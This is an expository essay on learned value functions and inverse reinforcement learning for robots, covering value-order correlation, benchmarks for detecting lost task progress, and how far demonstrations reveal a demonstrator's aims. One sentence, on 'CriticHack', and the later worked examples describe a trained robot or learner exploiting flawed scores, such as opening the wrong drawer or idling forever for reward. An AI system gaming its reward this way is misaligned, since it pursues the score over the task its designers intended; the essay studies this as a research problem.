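Researchers often test learned values with *value-order correlation*, or VOC. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the rank correlation between a model's values and the order of the frames in an expert video. VOC is 1 if the values rise with every frame and −1 if they fall with every frame. For example, values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 have one neighbouring pair out of order, which gives a VOC of 0.9.

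Ma and colleagues wanted a test that would be practical to run on hundreds of tasks, where training a robot on each set of values would take too many resources. They already knew that elapsed time was a confound. When they showed a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) a video's frames in order and asked how complete the task was, it tended to give steadily rising percentages for every video. The VOC scores were similar for successful and failed attempts.

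To address this, Ma and colleagues shuffled all the frames except the first, which they left in place because many videos look just as plausible backwards. The model then had to judge each frame by its content, and failed attempts became harder to put in order because their movements are repeated and irregular. On six simulated tasks, classifying an attempt as successful if its VOC was at least 0.5 was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. They note that VOC suits tasks whose frames have a single correct order, and works less well for wiping or stirring.

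Shuffling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *ROVER*, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025) created 543 simulated videos ranging from near-expert to almost random behaviour. They calculated progress mainly from the distances between the gripper, the object and its destination, so the labels don't depend on time. On near-expert videos, the values from ordered and shuffled frames both agreed reasonably well with these labels. The agreement weakened as the robot's behaviour got worse. With ordered frames, the model often reported steady progress while the robot was stalled or undoing earlier progress.

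### Testing for lost progress

Liang and colleagues built a larger test from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies that sometimes failed. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. In one video, a robot puts a book on a shelf and later sweeps both off the table. The score drops to 0 at that moment, whereas counting only completed actions would have left it at 0.25.

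They compared 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models, and looked at whether each one's score rose or fell from one second to the next. *Falling F1* combines two measures of how well an evaluator detects falls in the label:

- Precision (P) is the share of predicted falls that are real.
- Recall (R) is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicts.

The combined score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that saw the frames in order, had a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.244, for a combined score of 0.366. This was the best result from a single camera view.

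The table compares falling F1 with VOC, which Liang and colleagues calculate on successful attempts only, using ordinary correlation instead of ranks.

| Evaluator | Output | VOC | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | Fraction of the video that has passed | 1.000 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | Grade from 1 to 5 for the attempt so far | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | Progress at each frame | 0.832 | 0.214 |
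| RynnValue-4B | Seconds left | 0.459 | 0.235 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | Progress at key moments | 0.695 | 0.272 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Percentage complete at each frame | 0.898 | 0.366 |

The first row shows the problem with relying on VOC. A program that doesn't use the video gets a perfect score, higher than any real evaluator's, but detects none of the falls.

Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes in the labels, or about 10%, were falls. A program that always answered "falling" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.098, for a falling F1 of 0.178. RoboReward-4B is well below this baseline because it misses 96% of the falls. It misses them partly because it has only five grades, which are too coarse to register most changes.

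A low VOC doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is sensitive to falls either. Among the 18 specialised evaluators with a score for each frame of a single view, the rank correlation between VOC and falling F1 was 0.38. In about a third of pairs of these evaluators, the one with the higher VOC had the lower falling F1.

### When time and the task diverge

In 131 of the recorded attempts, the task label fell at some point or ended below completion. Liang and colleagues checked whether each evaluator's scores in these attempts correlated more strongly with the label or with elapsed time. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with elapsed time was stronger in most of the attempts. It was stronger in 75% of them for Robometer and in 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

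The learned values often track time more closely than the task, but only slightly. For every evaluator, the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05. Time and task progress still move together during much of a failed attempt, so this comparison has limited power to separate them.

The falls are also less dramatic than the toppled shelf. About half mark the end of a failed attempt, such as when a robot carries a flower to a vase and misses, and another 41% follow a dropped object or a bad release. Only 66 falls involve losing something the robot had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of those, far more than expected from its overall rate of predicting falls, while RoboReward detected none. These percentages are rough because the 66 falls come from only seven attempts.

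*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates time from the task more simply. It plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. In the corridor, this gives A, B, C, D, E, D, C, B, A. Its measure, Cycle-VOC, averages two correlations, one that is high when values rise in the first half and one that is high when they fall in the second. A clock scores 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, for an average of 0.

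They found that models that score well on forward progress can still respond poorly when progress reverses. But, as with rewound training videos, doing well on a reversed video doesn't mean a model can handle real setbacks. Without any examples of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90 on the group of tests that includes Cycle-VOC, but only 13 on the group about failure and recovery. The two groups use different measures, so the gap is hard to interpret, but no model tested without examples scored above 16 on failure and recovery.

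### Isolating the assumption

These results show that many evaluators fail to detect lost progress, but not that assuming the goal is at the end causes this, because the evaluators differ in too many other ways. RoboReward learned from attempts that people had graded, along with altered demonstrations. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised evaluator at detecting falls from a single view, trained on recordings of failure and recovery. The general-purpose models only followed a prompt. Neither TimeRewarder nor the network of Edwards and Isbell was among the 27 evaluators.

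Robometer and RynnValue scored only eight frames per video, and Liang and colleagues filled in the values between them. In the longest videos, that is about one frame every 15 seconds, so a brief fall in value could easily be lost. Some outputs also shouldn't always fall when the task label does. If a robot drops a cup but will probably pick it up again, the expected return can stay high.

To isolate the effect of the assumption, one could train the same network on the same videos with two sets of labels, one based on each frame's distance to the end of the recording and the other on the state of the task, as judged by people or a simulator. Because the two sets would nearly agree on successful demonstrations, one would train both versions twice, once on successes only and once on a mixture that includes failures and recoveries, then test all four networks on new videos in which progress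 is lost.

If both networks trained only on successes miss the falls, a lack of failures in the training data is enough to explain the problem. If only the network with task labels detects falls after training on the mixture, the end-based labels are at fault. Repeating the experiment with single frames and with ordered sequences would show how much the results depend on the network's ability to work out the time.

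*RoboValue* already provides 3,500 expert demonstrations, 100 for each of 35 tasks, and a separate test set with failures and recoveries. Someone would still have to label the task state in the demonstrations and record more failures for training.

Two existing comparisons come close to testing what happens without elapsed time as the label, but both kept it for most of the training. One removed the backward pairs from TimeRewarder, which changes what the network learns from the same videos. In the other, Qin and colleagues compared different ways of labelling retries.

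### Why final scores can still pick good recordings

Suppose a robot picks up a cup, drops it halfway and doesn't recover. The table compares the robot's true progress with the scores from an evaluator that never detects lost progress.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt, true progress and score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Dropped cup, true progress | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
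| Dropped cup, score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The evaluator misses the only fall, so its recall is 0. But its final score is 1 for the successful recording and 0.6 for the failed one, which is enough to choose the better one.

The same thing happens with real evaluators. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts to which RoboReward gave the highest final scores, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% in a random selection. The attempt with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete one in 85% of 28 tasks, compared with 44% by chance.

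These results also show that the evaluators track more than elapsed time. The fraction of time elapsed is 1 at the end of every recording, so it can't rank one attempt above another. An evaluator that ranks attempts well must be using something else in the video.

A model that detects falls well doesn't necessarily give good final scores either. Liang and colleagues looked at 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right motions without the required effect or broke a condition of the task, for example by using the wrong destination. VLAC-Cut gave half of them a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. Robometer, which has a lower falling F1, scored 9% of them that high.

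Weighting individual steps by value is more demanding than choosing whole recordings, because errors in the middle of a recording also matter. Ma and colleagues gave more weight to recorded actions that raised the value, and tested this on seven real tasks with a two-armed robot. Success at handing over a banana rose from 5 to 7 out of 10, but success at opening a drawer fell from 6 to 4. The camera view of the drawer didn't show enough detail to judge progress, and the average VOC for that task was 0.09, compared with 0.73 for the banana.

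Training a robot to maximise the values is harder still. A filter can only choose among existing recordings, so a rare mistake in the scores does limited damage. A robot in training keeps producing new behaviour and repeats whatever scores well, which is how the robot in *CriticHack* began opening the wrong drawer more often.

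## Does a learned value say what the demonstrator wanted?

Anyone who knows the value of every state can work out the rewards by turning the Bellman equation round:

r(s) = V(s) − γ · V(s′)

For C in the corridor, this gives a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. It also gives 0 for A, B and D. Nothing comes after E, so its reward equals its value, 1. The calculation only recovers the rewards that Edwards and Isbell stipulate before training starts.

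Inverting the values from the walk into the pit gives 0 at A and B and 1 at the pit. The coin-tosser behaves very differently, but inverting those values also gives 0 everywhere except E, where it gives 1, if one averages V(s′) over staying and stepping. So no recording could show that the demonstrator wanted something other than the last frame.

The network learns which states the recordings end in and how far other states are from those endings. Trained on pouring videos, it learns that they end with a full glass and that a half-full glass is closer to that ending than an empty one, without anyone describing a full glass to it. The method assumes that people wanted those endings, which is fairly safe for somebody pouring a drink.

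### When somebody locks the door

Ng and Russell recommended the reward "rather than the policy" as a transferable definition of a task. Their full sentence, which The Gradient quotes, doesn't mention values. A value function falls somewhere between the two, because it depends on the reward but also on the layout of the environment and how someone behaves there.

Suppose somebody locks the door between C and D. A longer route from B to D goes through rooms M and N, but no demonstrator took it because the route through C was quicker. As the most favorable case, assume the learned values were exactly right for the old layout, even in M and N.

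| State | Value with the door open | Value with the door locked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| B | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.590 |
| M | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| N | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

A learner at B that uses the old values to compare its neighbours goes to C. It can't get through the locked door to D, and B has a lower value than C, so it stays at C. More recordings of the old corridor wouldn't help, because the old values were already correct for that corridor.

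A learner that has the reward and a map of the new layout can solve the Bellman optimality equation again. The last column shows the resulting values. M is worth more than C, so the learner takes the long way round.

The value function contains this reward in a crude form, since a state with a value close to 1 is probably an ending. A learner could keep that information, discard the other values and plan afresh. A learner that uses the old values only for shaping can also find the way round, given enough practice. But inverting the old values using the new layout would wrongly suggest that the walker wanted to stand at C. The best state the walker can now reach from C is C itself, so the formula gives C a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.081.

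Values can transfer to a learner with a different body. Chang and colleagues expect this to work "as long as the overall solution strategy remains similar", and in their experiments values learned from one simulated agent sped up learning for another. But a robot too wide for the door at C would need a different strategy, as would a walker who finds the door locked.

### What learning values avoids

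Working out how to behave from a reward takes a lot of computation. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms guess a reward, compute the best policy for it, compare that policy with the demonstrations and adjust the guess. Each round requires solving a complete planning problem, whereas counting frames back from the end of a demonstration requires no planning. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) doubt that repeatedly guessing and planning can work for complicated physical systems. Their example is a group that tried to learn aerobatic helicopter flight this way, gave up, and recorded reference flights by human pilots instead.

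Values also guide the learner before it reaches the goal. Edwards and Isbell compare values with a classifier that recognises goal states and whose output is used as the reward. The classifier needs only examples of the goal, but it may give the learner little help along the way. They expect that a learner with more demonstration data will generally need less practice.

They also argue that hand-made rewards can trap a learner in a solution that is only locally good. For example, a reward for straight-line closeness to E would leave the walker stuck at the locked door. Values learned from people who had found the way round would lead the walker past it. But learned values can also contain traps, such as the local peaks that form where recordings stop early.

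### Many aims can explain the same walk

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from behaviour, but the behaviour leaves a lot open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much. They assume that the demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where λ sets how random the choices are. One can then choose any value function v at all, and there is exactly one reward that makes v correct and explains the observed policy π:

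r(s,a) = λ · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(s′)

The last two terms are the inversion from the start of this section. The first accounts for how often the demonstrator chooses each action.

Suppose a walker at C steps right or stays put with equal probability, and λ is 1. If v is 0 everywhere, both actions earn −0.693, so the walker doesn't care where it goes. If v contains the corridor's values, stepping right still earns −0.693 but staying put earns −0.612. This walker wants to reach E but likes standing at C just enough to be undecided, so it behaves the same way as the indifferent one.

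Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions per state, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for the value of each state. Edwards and Isbell fix them by assuming a particular reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell instead prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms others by as much as possible.

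An inferred reward can also lead to the expert's policy but give equal scores to two other policies when one is much worse, as Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) prove in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. In the corridor, a reward of 1 at E and 0 elsewhere gives the same score to standing at A forever and falling into the pit. Ranking the demonstrations from worst to best removes some of this ambiguity. Brown and colleagues produce the rankings automatically by cloning the demonstrator's policy, adding increasing amounts of noise and assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. Like Edwards and Isbell, they assume an order instead of asking someone to provide it.

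Inverse reinforcement learning also has to assume how the demonstrator's aims lead to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens if that assumption is wrong. An algorithm that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any departure from it. If it instead assumes random errors, its inferred reward still leads to the right policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

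A tired walker who rests at C more often than it walks on breaks this condition, and the algorithm may identify resting at C as the aim. Counting frames avoids this mistake because the rests lower C's value, while E keeps its value of 1 and D still ranks above C. The method is robust to odd behaviour because it assumes the goal instead of inferring it from the behaviour.

The locked door is a problem for inferred rewards too. Before somebody locked it, pushing right at C always led to D, so the walker's behaviour couldn't show how it would feel about pushing right and staying at C. One reward that fits the old behaviour might assign 0 to this event and another 100, and the two lead to opposite behaviour once the door is locked. Skalse and Abate prove that for any observed behaviour, there are two rewards that explain it equally well but are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's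 measure allows. This holds even if the two environments differ in only one state, and a similar result holds for a change in the discount factor. The reward in the locked-door example transferred because it was the true one, and a learner can't count on inferring the true reward.

On the other hand, a change in the environment can reveal more about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing demonstrators with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. For example, if the walker takes the long way round after somebody locks the door, it probably wants something on the other side. The proof requires the demonstrators' full policies, including actions, so a single video of each walk wouldn't be enough.

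### Learning the value first and the reward from it

Dvijotham and Todorov also learn values from states alone, but without stipulating the goal. They need to know the *passive dynamics*, p(s′|s), which describe how the system moves if nobody controls it. They assume that the demonstrator can choose any probabilities for the next state and pays a cost that grows with the departure from passive movement. Each state has its own cost too, and the demonstrator minimises the total. With v(s) as the expected total cost from state s, the best choice is

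π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) · exp(−v(s′))

so a state that the demonstrator enters more often than passive movement would must have a low cost still to come.

Suppose an uncontrolled walker would step left, stay or step right equally often. The observed walker, at B, C and D, steps right 9 times in 13, stays 3 times and steps left once. Each option is three times as common as the one to its left, so v falls by log 3, or 1.10, with each step towards E. For a task that ends at a goal, the cost of being in a state is then

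q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′|s) · exp(−v(s′))

which gives log(13/9), or 0.37, for each of B, C and D. The walker behaves as if every moment before E were slightly unpleasant.

Here, different recordings could have given a different answer. If the walker had stepped left, stayed and stepped right equally often, v would be the same everywhere and every state cost would be zero. Counting frames would still make the last state the goal, even if the walker had only drifted there.

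The answer depends just as much on the passive dynamics. If a moving walkway in the corridor carried people to the right 9 times in 13 without any effort on their part, the same recording would show no preference for E.

The method fits v with a single optimisation, without solving the planning problem. Dvijotham and Todorov tested it on grid worlds that didn't quite fit their assumptions. Its policies were 6% worse than the best possible on a small grid and 0.3% worse on a large one. However, they gave the method the exact frequencies of the demonstrator's movements, which is equivalent to unlimited data.

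Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use fewer assumptions about the form of the task. They learn one function, Q(s,a), which defines a policy that picks actions in proportion to exp(Q(s,a)). The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), and every step has an implied reward:

r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

Training raises this reward on the expert's steps and lowers the value of the states where episodes begin. Raising every value by the same amount doesn't help, because the higher starting values cancel the gain in reward. Q must be higher for the expert's steps than for the alternatives, taking into account where each step leads. A penalty on large rewards then selects one of the many solutions that would explain the behaviour.

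With a single demonstration, a simulated humanoid trained this way scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a hopping task, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, even though the method never sees a reward. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

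| Method | What it uses in place of known rewards | Needs recorded actions? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting frames from the end | A stipulated goal in the last frame | No | Recordings that end at the goal |
| Comparison with passive movement | The demonstrator's departures from passive movement | No | The passive dynamics, a particular form of control cost and an optimal demonstrator |
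| Inverse soft-Q learning | The expert's choices and a penalty on large rewards | Yes, except in one variant | Observed transitions, usually from practice in the environment |

The variant without recorded actions takes states from the demonstrations and actions from the learner's own policy. The learner then has to find out where those actions lead, because a video of someone else can't show that.

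### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Using V as a reward can keep a learner from ever finishing, even if V is exact. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study a confusion that does less harm. People watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. Most algorithms assume that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. An algorithm trained on such judgements learns the *optimal advantage*, which is how much worse an action is than the best one:

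A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose every time step in the corridor gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. At C, stepping right has an advantage of 0, staying put −1 and stepping left −2. Using these advantages as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, because the highest possible total from any state is 0 and a learner gets it only by taking the best action every time. As with shaping by the optimal values, the immediate reward already identifies the best action, so a learner that has the advantages can pick the action with the highest one and doesn't need reinforcement learning.

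Errors in the learned advantages can do more damage. Adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change how clips of equal length compare, so people's preferences between them can't rule it out. Suppose 1.5 is added and the advantages are used as rewards. Stepping right at C then earns 1.5, and staying put earns 0.5. Walking to E earns 3 in total, but staying put earns 0.5 per step indefinitely, so a learner that maximizes total reward never finishes. A learner that picks the action with the highest advantage still steps right.

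Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using learned advantages in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They predicted that the outcome would depend on whether the learner could make a net gain by going around a loop. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, brought the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't completely remove the problem.

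They suggest that developers of chat models such as ChatGPT have been learning advantages without intending to. Fine-tuning treats each reply as a separate problem, as if γ were 0. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward in a longer conversation, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage.

An advantage used as a reward also fails at the locked door. Pushing right at C used to be the best action, so it still gets a reward of 0 when the door doesn't open. Entering M from B gets −1 because it used to be a detour. The learner therefore pushes at the door forever. These rewards lead to the best policy in the old corridor, but they reflect which actions were good there, and the goal of reaching E cannot be recovered from them alone.

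### How much of an aim the values contain

Whether this matters depends on what the values are for. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner that only has to imitate a person can use an inferred reward that misrepresents the person's intentions, as long as it helps the learner imitate them. The reward has to be accurate if the purpose is to find out what the person wants. The same distinction applies to learned values. A robot can fill glasses in a familiar kitchen even if its values don't capture why anybody wants a full glass.

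A value function learned under the end-of-trajectory assumption only partly describes what the demonstrator wanted. It can identify the kind of state in which the recordings end, which is part of the aim and often the hardest part to write down. It doesn't capture how much the demonstrator cared about the goal compared with other things, such as not breaking a vase, or what the demonstrator would do if the usual route were closed.

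The method also can't establish that the ending was the aim. If a walker slipped into a pit, an observer who knew that the floor beside it was slippery would not conclude that the walker had wanted to fall in, but counting frames to the end of the recording treats the fall as the goal. When the method gets the aim right, it is largely because somebody chose recordings that end at the goal. Edwards and Isbell knew the goal of each task before training the network.
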